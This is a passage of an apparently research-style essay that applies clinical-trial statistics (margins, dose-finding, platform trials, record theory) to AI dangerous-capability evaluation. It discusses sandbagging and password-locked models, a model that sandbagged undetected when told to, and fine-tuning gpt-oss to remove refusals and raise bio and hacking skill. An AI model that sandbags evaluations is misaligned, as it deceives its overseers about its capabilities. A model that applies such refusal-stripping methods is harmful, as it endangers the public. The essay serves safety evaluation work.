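The reasoning behind the 59-failure rule also applies to the evaluator's method, so the number of controls matters. If each sandbagging model counts as one trial, two successes out of two rule out only a failure rate above 78% at 95% confidence, and ten out of ten would rule out a rate above 26%. Taylor and colleagues accordingly offer no statistical guarantee.

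Evaluators also need a constancy assumption, namely that a method which worked on last year's locked models will work on a new one. The new model may be better at recognising tests. If it is, Kaur notes, the success rate measured on the control will overstate how well the method works on the new model. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when told to, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

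### Trials with people

Some evaluations measure how much a model helps a person. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Uplift is a difference between two groups, so margins apply to it directly.

In the eight-week biology trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices completed the core tasks with or without AI. The trial set no margin below which a benefit from AI would count as negligible, so this result doesn't establish that AI gave no meaningful help. The participants worked without protocols or teachers, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

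Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial to find out whether AI helps. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, which would have given the trial about 90% power. The tasks were much harder than expected. They calculated that, at the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

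The trial still rules out some effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and on the same data AI could have raised the success rate by at most about seven percentage points. Whether the trial shows that dangerous uplift is absent depends on the margin:

| Margin | Does the trial rule it out? |
|---|---|
| AI multiplies the success rate by 2.8 | Yes, narrowly |
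| AI doubles the success rate | No |
| AI adds 15 percentage points | Yes |
| AI adds 5 percentage points | No |

Anthropic used 2.8 as its limit for acceptable risk when it tested Claude Opus 4, though for written plans rather than laboratory work. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, gave the 15-point figure as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. Neither figure was a margin for this trial. An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing the results could pick whichever gave the preferred answer, so the FDA expects investigators to specify it in advance.

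Ruling out a smaller effect takes a much larger trial. Suppose 6% of people succeed without AI, and the evaluator wants to rule out a doubling to 12%. If AI has no effect, a trial with 90% power and a one-sided alpha of 2.5% needs about 330 people per group. Ruling out an increase to 9% takes about 1,300 per group. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials and found that the median study had 110 participants in total.

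Careless conduct can also make a capability look absent. Hong and colleagues counted people who dropped out as failures, which is standard in a superiority trial but tends to make the groups look alike. For example, the AI group's lead in cell culture was smaller among all participants than among those who attended regularly. For non-inferiority trials, European drug regulators want the analysis of all participants and the analysis of those who followed the protocol to reach similar conclusions.

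The control group may also use AI without permission. Four people in the internet group admitted doing so, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Paskov and colleagues heard that such use is hard to prevent now that so many everyday tools include AI.

People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than the others, so the trial had some assay sensitivity, meaning it could detect at least one kind of help. There is no comparable evidence that it could detect help with the full sequence of tasks. A third group with an expert tutor would have provided a positive control. If even the tutor's students had rarely finished in eight weeks, the trial would have been too short to show that AI doesn't help.

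Several of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried about what the trials measure. One pointed out that a trial shows how well people use AI today, while a developer deciding on a release wants to know how well they will use it after a few years of practice. Four new leading models came out while the biology trial was running. Its METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still reliable. The same author reports that the trial cost $1.9 million, most of it for expenses that wouldn't increase if participants tested more models.

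New standards for these trials could make matters worse if evaluators apply them without a margin. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends an alpha of 0.5%, a tenth of the usual level, for claims of a new effect of AI, and recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals. The strict alpha makes sense when a company claims its product helps people work faster. When the claim is that AI helps people make weapons, it makes a real danger easier to miss, so an evaluator should apply the strict standard to the claim that uplift is below the margin.

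## Did the treatment fail, or was the dose too low?

A trial that rules out a worthwhile benefit does so only at the dose the patients took. Similarly, an evaluator who rules out a 5% success rate does so only for the token budget and the amount of extra training, if any, that the model was given. If either was too low, the test may have missed a capability that an attacker with more resources would find.

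Drug companies try to settle the dose before the large confirmatory trial. *Lower-dose prescriptions in the post-marketing situation and the influencing factors thereon* outlines the usual sequence. In phase I, investigators give several doses to healthy adults to see how much people can tolerate. In phase II, they give different doses to a small number of patients, see how the benefit changes with the dose, and recommend a dose or range. Phase III then tests that recommendation.

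Any mistake in the recommended dose carries over into the phase III trial. The trial from earlier sections has 90% power to detect the planned effect. If the sponsor picks a dose that delivers only half of that effect, the power falls to 37%. The 20% rule based on the current trend would then stop the trial at its halfway point 43% of the time, even if a higher dose would have worked.

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) reviewed 302 new drugs that companies first submitted to the FDA between 2000 and 2012. The agency turned down 151 of them at the first attempt, and uncertainty about the dose was among the reasons in 24 cases (15.9%). Some companies had explored too few doses. Others had conflicting results from studies of the same dose, or side effects at a dose higher than patients seemed to need. Sacks and colleagues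 noted that companies often fix the dose early and seldom compare doses formally in phase III.

The count leaves out drugs that failed in phase III and were never submitted to the FDA for approval, so we can't use it to estimate how often a poor dose makes a trial fail.

### Two drugs that got a second dose

Gemtuzumab ozogamicin is an antibody that carries a toxin to leukaemia cells. The FDA approved it in 2000 at 9 mg per square metre of body surface, with at least two weeks between doses. A later trial added the drug to chemotherapy and found no benefit and more deaths, according to *Antibody-drug conjugates combinations in cancer treatment*. Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2010.

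Investigators then tried three doses of 3 mg within a week. In a trial of 280 patients, two-year event-free survival (roughly, being alive without a relapse) was 40.8% with the drug plus chemotherapy, compared with 17.1% with chemotherapy alone, according to *New Drug Updates in Hematologic Malignancies*. The FDA approved the drug again in 2017. *Mechanisms of ADC Toxicity and Strategies to Increase ADC Tolerability* attributes the improvement to the schedule. Side effects depend on the peak concentration in the blood, while the benefit depends on total exposure, so three small doses are safer than one large dose with the same total.

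Gantenerumab's second chance went less well. Like aducanumab, whose dose Biogen changed partway through its trials, it is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques. Roche gave 797 patients with early Alzheimer's disease a placebo or one of two doses of gantenerumab, 105 mg or 225 mg, every four weeks. Roche had chosen those doses after a study of 16 patients in which the equivalent of about 330 mg caused brain swelling and small bleeds.

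Roche stopped a trial of gantenerumab in prodromal Alzheimer's disease when the planned futility analysis put the predicted chance of success at 6%, below the 15% limit. *A phase III randomized trial of gantenerumab in prodromal Alzheimer's disease* (Ostrowitzki, Lasser et al., 2017) reports signs from exploratory analyses that higher doses had a greater effect, and suggests that patients might need a higher dose to benefit.

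Roche tested that idea in two more trials, which used 1,020 mg every four weeks, about 4.5 times the earlier maximum. Alzforum's *Gantenerumab Mystery* reports that a similar dose had completely cleared plaques from half the participants in earlier follow-up studies. But in one of Roche's two trials, patients declined by 3.35 points on the drug and 3.65 on placebo, and in the other by 2.82 and 3.01, according to SPS's *Two Phase 3 Trials of Gantenerumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*, a summary on a British health service site. Neither difference was statistically significant.

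Critics of any null result in elicitation can suggest that the testers didn't try hard enough, just as the sponsor of any failed drug can suggest that the dose was too low. Gemtuzumab shows that sponsors are sometimes right. But the futility finding for gantenerumab was still correct at the higher dose, which nobody could have known without testing that dose.

### Measuring the whole curve

MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling), which the statisticians Bretz, Pinheiro and Branson published in 2005, analyses all the doses in a phase II trial together. Comparing each dose with a placebo separately ignores that neighbouring doses should have similar effects.

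Before the trial, the investigators list several plausible shapes for the dose-response curve, such as a straight line, a quick climb that levels off, or a curve that stays near zero at low doses and then climbs. For each shape, they work out the weighted sum of the group averages that would stand out most clearly if that shape were correct. After the trial, they calculate a z value for each weighted sum and compare the largest with a critical value that allows for having tried several shapes. If the largest z value exceeds the critical value, they conclude that the benefit depends on the dose, then fit a curve and use it to estimate the dose that gives the effect they want.

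Suppose five groups of 50 patients take 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80 mg. Their average improvements, measured in standard deviations, are 0, 0.25, 0.33, 0.40 and 0.44. If the investigators compare each dose with the placebo, the best has a z of 2.22, short of the 2.44 they need when testing four doses. If they had instead listed two shapes, a straight line and a curve that levels off, the second would give a z of 2.48, above the 2.15 they need for two shapes. The fitted curve is:

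effect = 0.5 × dose / (10 + dose)

Doubling the dose from 40 to 80 mg increases the effect by only about a ninth, so 40 mg looks like a sensible choice. A sponsor who had tested only 7 mg would have seen about half the effect of 40 mg, the same shortfall that cut the phase III trial's power to 37%.

### Project Optimus

Cancer drugs have often reached the market at the maximum tolerated dose, the highest that most patients can bear. This made sense for older chemotherapy, which tends to kill more tumour cells at higher doses. Many newer drugs block a single target, and once they have blocked it, higher doses mainly add side effects.

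The FDA therefore often approved a cancer drug and asked the company to study its dose afterwards. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* cites an analysis in which 78 of 132 new cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2022 carried a requirement to collect more dosing information. *US FDA's Dose Optimization Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments of Oncology Approvals* covers an earlier group of 42 drugs. Of the 14 with dose-related requirements or commitments, 10 had started at the maximum tolerated dose, and the follow-up changed the label for six.

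Project Optimus, which the FDA announced in 2021, aims to move dose optimisation before approval. According to *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*, one of its measures is a randomised phase II comparison of two doses that both seem likely to work, so that the company can choose the lower one if it works as well.

Regulators mostly worry about doses that are too high. About 20% of the new drugs that reached the US market between 1980 and 1999 later had their dose changed, and about four in five of those changes were reductions for safety. AI evaluators usually worry that elicitation is too weak, but they can use the same kind of dose comparison, trying at least two strengths of elicitation before the test that decides whether the model passes.

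### Tokens as a dose

Test-time compute, the computation a model may use while working on a task, is the easiest dose to vary. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests of recent models on hacking tasks, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

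AISI gives an example of a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If a model in the running example had a 1% success rate with 2 million tokens and improved at that pace, it would cross the 5% danger level at about 3.3 million. The pace is illustrative, and a single hard task may behave differently from an average over many. Still, a model could pass or fail the same test depending on a budget that the evaluator might have set for convenience.

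In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. That is roughly half a dozen tasks, but a test with a smaller budget would have recorded them as beyond the models.

The token budget also affected estimates of how long a task the models could handle. AISI's time horizon is like METR's but requires the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14. The estimated pace of progress over the past year was about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. An evaluator who keeps last year's budget may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the one before.

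### Where more tokens barely helped

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI paper behind several of these results, tested six models on five other benchmarks. They raised the budget far beyond the usual level on some of them, and also checked what happened when they split the largest budget across ten independent runs instead of spending it on one:

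| Benchmark | Budget raised from | To | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from ten runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
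| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. The clearest counterexample is HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens and a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing.

AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. In a medical conversation, a model has little it can check. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the knowledge, or that the scaffold or the automated grader may have hidden an improvement.

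In the last column, ten short runs did much better on HealthBench than one long run with the same total budget, much as gemtuzumab did better in three small doses. For this comparison, a run counted as a success if its best answer scored above the overall median. An evaluator who varied only the length of a run would have concluded too early that extra computation was useless. However, the gain depends on somebody recognising the best answer, and the models themselves often followed a good answer with a worse one.

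A model that fails a task after running out of tokens wouldn't necessarily have succeeded with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely improved its success rate. One doubling is a small increase on a logarithmic scale, so this is weaker evidence of a plateau than the HealthBench result.

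### Has the curve levelled off?

McFadyen and colleagues take the improvement over the last doubling of the budget, convert it to a rate per tenfold increase, and treat the curve as nearly flat if that rate is below one percentage point. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

If a model's success rate is 1% and rises by less than a point with each tenfold increase in dose, reaching 5% would take more than a 10,000-fold increase, assuming the curve keeps its shape. The check is hard to apply when successes are rare, though. One point per tenfold increase is about 0.3 points per doubling, and an evaluator would need about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at a 0.3% success rate.

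A curve can also stay at zero for a long time before rising, as in the last of the three shapes in the MCP-Mod example. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who ran the SPRT chart on that task with a limit of 10 million tokens would have seen 72 straight failures and cleared every model.

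AISI found a way to anticipate when a token budget will be too small. Across 289 cyber and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour of work to billions for a week. This trend gives evaluators a reason to reject a budget before testing, though the variation around it is large and AISI has checked it only in those two fields.

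Researchers disagree about whether the curves level off at all. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, finds that in every release period it covers, models' performance stops improving past some number of tokens. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that researchers testing agents on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, expected the curves to bend soon, but that with more data they never quite did. METR (2026) points out that a score "at the plateau" is meaningless if the curve never reaches one. In that case, the evaluator should report the curve itself or the score at a stated budget.

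Evaluators can measure several points on the dose-response curve from a single run. A patient who takes 80 mg can't report what 10 mg would have done, but a run with 50 million tokens also shows whether the model would have succeeded within 10 million. METR warns that this works only if the model would have worked the same way under the smaller limit. An agent told it has a week may plan differently from one told it has a day.

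### Fine-tuning as a second dose

An attacker who has a model's weights can also train it further and choose how much. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

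The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it on biology, using a web browser and expert data, and separately on hacking. The biology training raised scores substantially on several tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one test of planning biological attacks, the released model scored zero, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

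Training the model on 264 practice hacking challenges made little difference. The model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. All versions scored zero on realistic simulated networks unless they received hints. None of the other methods the researchers tried, including training on successful examples and choosing the best of several proposed actions, added more than four points.

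OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that even with this training the model did not reach the company's High threshold in either field. That is better evidence than a test of the released model, because Wallace and colleagues used a strong dose and described the attacker it was meant to match. They acknowledged that the dose might still have been too low, since their data was limited and their scaffolds were basic. They also hadn't tried training the model on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

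Later work suggests that training length needs its own dose-response curve. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as the attacker continues training, so a defence that survives a short test may fail a longer one.

Fine-tuning isn't always a stronger dose than prompting. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, full fine-tuning brought two password-locked models to average accuracies of only 28% and 18%, while five worked examples in the prompt brought them to 58% and 51%. The first model's fine-tuning results varied by about 17 points across five trials. By contrast, a single correct answer was enough to unlock the sandbagging models of Taylor and colleagues. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model once, with one recipe, has therefore tested only one dose, and another run or recipe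 might give a different result.

### What limits the dose

Toxicity sets an upper limit on a drug's dose, which phase I trials help to find, but elicitation has no such limit. Giving a model too many tokens wastes money and occasionally worsens its performance, but the model can try again from the same starting point. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average. The SPRT in the running example needs about 113 attempts to clear a model with a 1% success rate, which would cost about $1,100 at that price. Tasks that need billions of tokens or expert graders would cost far more.

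The evaluator therefore has to set the limit by deciding what an attacker could afford. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests calculating the cost per success, or total spending on all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high for small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that would fail anyway. An economical attacker would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, though a wealthy one might spend more.

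The attacker's situation matters as much as the money. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They thought that many tries might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws but would probably deter an attacker who had to stay hidden on a live system.

Once the evaluator has fixed the attacker's limit, testing can follow the same order as in medicine. The evaluator first runs a modest number of attempts at that limit, in both long and parallel runs, to see where performance is still rising. The evaluator then runs the formal test with fresh attempts, using the setting that gave the best results. If performance is still rising at the limit, a pass applies only to attackers with that budget or less.

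A drug's toxic dose stays roughly the same, but falling token prices let an attacker buy more tokens for the same money. AISI expects some capabilities that are now too expensive to use to become affordable this way. A clearance should therefore state the budget in tokens as well as dollars, so that later readers can tell when attackers can afford to exceed it.

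## What happens when new elicitation methods keep arriving?

An evaluator can clear a model in March after every known elicitation method has failed, and a researcher can publish a better method in June. Drug researchers face a similar problem when new drugs for a disease appear during trials of older ones. One response is a platform trial, a continuing trial in which investigators can add and drop treatments that share a control group.

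### How a platform trial drops and adds treatments

STAMPEDE is a platform trial for men with advanced prostate cancer who are starting long-term hormone therapy. It opened in October 2005 with six groups, called arms. The control arm received hormone therapy alone, and the other five received it with one or two extra drugs. Five separate trials would have needed five control groups instead of one.

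*Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) explains how the investigators dropped arms. At three interim analyses, they compared each arm with the control on failure-free survival, roughly the time before the treatment stops working. They measured the difference with a hazard ratio, the rate of failures in the arm divided by the rate in the control group. The cut-off was 1.00 at the first analysis, 0.92 at the second and 0.89 at the third, so an arm had to look better each time to keep recruiting. The investigators assumed that any drug that prolonged life would first delay failure by at least as much.

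Two of the arms included celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug. At the second look, the hazard ratio for celecoxib was 0.98, and the trial's steering committee closed both arms on 6 April 2011. The other arms kept recruiting at nearly the same pace, with 47 patients in the four weeks before the change and 42 in the four weeks after.

On 15 November 2011, the investigators added an arm for a new drug, abiraterone. They had reason to expect it to help because it blocks an enzyme that prostate cancer cells need to make male hormones. Hormone therapy lowers the levels of these hormones, which feed the cancer, but it eventually fails in most men, apparently because the cancer cells start making the hormones themselves. Five-year survival among men whose cancer had spread was 60% with abiraterone and 41% without it (James, Clarke and colleagues, 2022, *Abiraterone acetate plus prednisolone for metastatic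 patients starting hormone therapy*).

The celecoxib result was a sound reason to close two arms, but it left open whether some other drug could improve on hormone therapy. Other platform trials have closed arms in the same way. RECOVERY tested treatments for patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the UK. According to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, its leaders announced that hydroxychloroquine didn't work and, eleven days later, that dexamethasone did. By the time they reported on a third treatment in *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, they had closed all three arms, were studying four more treatments and had left room for others. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* counts about 50 arms added across six platform trials and reports that investigators had stopped more than half of those arms.

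*Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025), by the designer of the breast cancer trial I-SPY 2, describes the trial as "potentially never-ending", although it ran only from 2010 to 2022. Investigators dropped a drug if its predicted chance of later success fell too low. A drug "graduated" if it had at least an 85% predicted chance of beating the control in a hypothetical 300-patient trial, according to *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*. Nine of the 23 treatments graduated.

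### Comparing a new arm with old controls

When a new arm opens, the trial already has control patients from earlier years, known as non-concurrent controls. Using them makes the comparison more precise, and *Developing generic templates to shape the future* points out that the potential gain is larger the later an arm enters. But conditions may have changed, for example if doctors now treat patients better or measure outcomes differently.

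Suppose a new arm has 100 patients, alongside 100 current controls and 300 older ones. Using all 400 controls instead of only the current ones cuts the standard error by about a fifth. But if today's patients do better than the older ones by a tenth of a standard deviation for some unrelated reason, a useless drug will look slightly effective. Its chance of passing a one-sided test at the 2.5% level will rise to about 10%.

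The STAMPEDE investigators compare each new arm only with control patients who joined after that arm opened. This seems justified, since in 2011 they updated the standard treatment for some men to include radiotherapy. I-SPY 2 included earlier control patients as well, but Berry's "time machine" adjusted their results for trends over time and gave them less weight. This gave each drug a control group roughly ten times the size of its own arm.

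An evaluator who compares a new scaffold with a baseline run from six months earlier takes the same risk. The developer may have updated the model behind the same name, or the websites the agent searches may have changed. But if the evaluator has a frozen copy of the model and the tasks run offline, old baseline runs are as good as new ones.

### Error rates when there are many arms

Each new arm in a platform trial is another chance for a useless drug to pass. With 20 useless drugs, each tested at a one-sided 2.5%, the chance that at least one passes can reach about 40% (Robertson, Wason and colleagues, 2023, *Online error rate control for platform trials*).

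Statisticians disagree about whether to correct for this. The STAMPEDE investigators used the same error rate for abiraterone as for the original arms. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* defends that choice if each comparison counts as a separate investigation, as it would if every company ran its own trial. Sharing a control group slightly lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but it also makes false positives more likely to occur together. If the control patients happen to do badly, several useless drugs can look good at once.

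The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the allowed error equally among the tests, but investigators on a platform trial don't know how many tests there will be, so they have to guess a maximum. Online error control handles tests that arrive one at a time, and some versions relax the standard for later tests when earlier ones succeed. Robertson and colleagues applied several of these methods to seven STAMPEDE results, allowing for up to 20 arms. Without a correction, three arms passed at the 2.5% level. With Bonferroni's correction, only abiraterone passed, and the next arm would have needed a p-value below 0.0013. A method called LOND raised that limit to 0.0025, while two other methods were so strict that even abiraterone failed.

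An evaluator should be cautious about adopting these corrections. In the running example, a plan of 132 attempts raises the alarm if four or more succeed. If the evaluator runs that plan with each of 20 methods, and the model's success rate is 1% with every method, at least one will probably raise a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction, which splits the 5% false-alarm allowance evenly across the 20 methods, raises the cut-off to six successes. Alternatively, the evaluator could repeat the plan for any method that raises the alarm and count only a second alarm.

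| Rule | Chance of a false alarm if all 20 methods have a 1% rate | Chance of missing a method with a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four successes, no correction | 60% | 10% |
| Six successes | 4% | 35% |
| Four successes, then four more in a fresh run | 4% | 19% |

The correction prevents false alarms, but it also misses more than a third of dangerous methods. Rerunning prevents as many false alarms and misses fewer dangerous methods, and for an acceptable model it adds only about 120 attempts to the original 2,640. Rerunning still misses more dangerous methods than using no correction, so an evaluator who cares mainly about false clearance might accept the false alarms.

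If the evaluator reverses the null hypothesis, presuming that the model is dangerous and clearing it only after ruling out a 5% success rate with every method, then adding methods doesn't raise the risk of a false clearance. To clear a dangerous model, the evaluator would have to wrongly rule out that success rate for the method that makes it dangerous, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding methods does raise the chance of needless safeguards.

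### Do methods behave like arms?

The comparison between the two kinds of testing looks like this:

| Platform trial | Elicitation |
|---|---|
| A disease | A capability that one model may have |
| A treatment arm | A method, such as a scaffold or a fine-tuning recipe |
| The shared control group | A baseline run with a simple prompt |
| Closing an arm for futility | Giving up on one method |
| Adding an arm | Trying a new method on the same model |

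STAMPEDE's investigators used failure-free survival to judge treatment arms long before they had enough deaths to compare. An evaluator could likewise judge a scaffold by how many steps of a task the agent completes, because full successes may be too rare to separate a good scaffold from a bad one. This works only if partial progress really does come before success.

The investigators also had criteria for admitting a new drug, including a convincing biological reason, independent peer review and enough patients to add it without compromising the other arms. Before adding a new method, evaluators could similarly ask what in the failed transcripts suggests that it would help, so that the list of methods doesn't grow with every new idea.

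A platform trial estimates each drug's effect separately, whereas an evaluator wants to know the success rate of the best method an attacker could use. Adding a method can raise that rate but never lower it. Conditional power doesn't help here because it assumes the remaining data will come from one fixed effect.

Elicitation methods also combine more freely than drugs, which may interact dangerously. An attacker with ten compatible techniques has 1,023 ways to use them alone or together. The evaluator can't test every combination, and a technique that failed alone may work with another.

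### The chance that the next method is the best

The probability that an untried method would beat everything the evaluator has tried is simple to calculate in the special case where the methods are exchangeable. This means that the order in which the evaluator tries them carries no information about how good they are, as if the list had been shuffled.

After nine methods, the evaluator tries a tenth. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the tenth is the best is 1 in 10. If the evaluator tries three more methods instead of one, the chance that the best of the 12 is among the new three is 3/12, or 25%. In general, the chance that the best of the next k methods beats the best of the n already tried is k/(n + k).

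This is a standard result in the theory of records, which Krug's *Records in a changing world* reviews. It holds for any distribution of quality among the methods, provided there are no ties. If ties are possible, the formula gives an upper limit on the chance that a new method does strictly better.

The chance that a later method will beat the evaluator's best result falls slowly as the evaluator tries more methods. To get it down to 5%, the evaluator must try 19 methods for every one still to come. If the rest of the world will try 100 more methods on a model, the evaluator would have to try 1,900 first. The wait for a better method is also hard to predict. After nine methods, there is an even chance that one of the next nine will beat the best so far, but also a 10% chance that none of the next 81 will. Krug points out that the average wait for the next record is infinite.

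A new method can be the best so far without being dangerous. If the previous best succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, a new one that succeeds on 0.2% changes nothing. The formula also doesn't use the scores, so it can't distinguish a model far below the threshold from one just under it.

### When methods improve

Exchangeability is a doubtful assumption because people who invent methods learn from earlier ones. Krug describes a similar problem in sport. If athletes stayed equally good, new Olympic records should become rarer with each Games, yet records kept falling. The statistician Yang tried to explain this by allowing for about 8% more competitors every four years, but that growth wasn't enough. Other researchers then modelled athletes who were improving as well.

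If elicitation methods steadily improve, the chance that the next one sets a new record stops shrinking and settles at a constant level. The table compares methods that are equally good on average with methods that improve by an average of 8% of a standard deviation with each new method. It assumes that quality follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

| Methods already tried | Chance that the next is the best, if methods are alike | Chance if they improve slightly |
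|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 15% |
| 19 | 5% | 11% |
| 99 | 1% | 10% |

Improvement this small would be hard to notice from one method to the next, but after 99 methods it makes a new record ten times as likely.

A growing supply of methods has a similar effect even if their average quality doesn't change. If the number of new methods doubles each year, about half of all methods ever tried are from the latest year, so there is about a 50% chance that the best one is among them.

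Evaluators can look for signs of improvement by counting how many of their methods set a new record score. If the methods are exchangeable, meaning that later ones are no more likely to score higher than earlier ones, ten of them should set an average of 2.9 records, counting the first method as one. Six or more records would happen only 2% of the time, so an evaluator who sees six should expect more records. *On the records* (2017) notes that, with steady improvement, one broken record makes another more likely, so a recent breakthrough is a reason to continue testing.

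Other departures from exchangeability bias the formula in the opposite direction. If a team tries its most promising ideas first, later ones will tend to be worse, and the formula will overestimate the value of the next idea. But this applies only to ideas the team already has. New ideas can come from studying failures, as the abiraterone arm came from studying why hormone therapy fails. An evaluator may read 60 failed transcripts, notice that the agent keeps losing track of its files, and build a scaffold that fixes this. Nobody could have listed that scaffold beforehand. Statistical methods for platform trials have trouble with this too. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that later comparisons depend on earlier results, a dependence their simulations leave out.

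The formula therefore works best as a rough benchmark. An evaluator who claims that the chance of a better method is much lower than k/(n + k) should be able to explain why, perhaps by showing that several independent teams have run out of ideas.

### Later methods on the same model

Many researchers have raised a model's scores without training a new one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected early examples, which they called post-training enhancements, such as giving a model tools, prompting it to reason step by step, building agents and choosing the best of many answers. They estimated that it would have taken more than five times as much training compute to match the gain from most enhancements, and more than 20 times as much to match some. Fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost less than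 1% as much as the original training.

GPT-3.5 inside an agent scaffold scored higher on a programming test than GPT-4 with a simple prompt, although GPT-4 was probably trained with about ten times as much compute. The scaffold let the model explore several solutions, test its code and learn from its mistakes. It also used about 80 times as much computation per problem, so some of the gain came from the extra computation.

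Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warned that the published results they relied on may be exaggerated, since inventors tend to choose tests on which their methods do well. The individual multiples are rough. Still, several of the enhancements built on earlier ones. For instance, training a second model to check answers had already improved results in mathematics, and a later team improved them further by training the checker on each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer.

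The example of GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71% with a new scaffold, is closer to the concerns of evaluators because it tested a hacking skill. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, then asked what an attacker could do with an open-weight model and a small budget, equal to eight hours on one high-end chip. They allowed the attacker no outside help, such as a stronger model or expert advice. The attacker could use five kinds of improvement:

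- making more attempts at each task
- letting each attempt run for longer
- having the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow, using the scores of earlier designs
- retraining the model on its own successful attempts

Within that budget, performance on a set of hacking challenges rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The challenges came from a competition for high school students, and the test set had only 36 of them, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Unlike the other four, retraining also changes the model. But the prompt and workflow changes show how failures can lead to new methods with no person involved.

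A method that helps one model may do nothing for another. *Humains-Junior* (2025) applied the same structured prompt to several models in a small test of factual accuracy:

| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3% | 74.0% |

With 100 questions per model, the smaller differences could be due to chance. But an evaluator who tried the prompt only on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had no reason to use it again, and might have missed the improvement in GPT-4o. An arm closed for one model should therefore stay open for the next. Davidson and colleagues found that some enhancements work only once a model is large enough.

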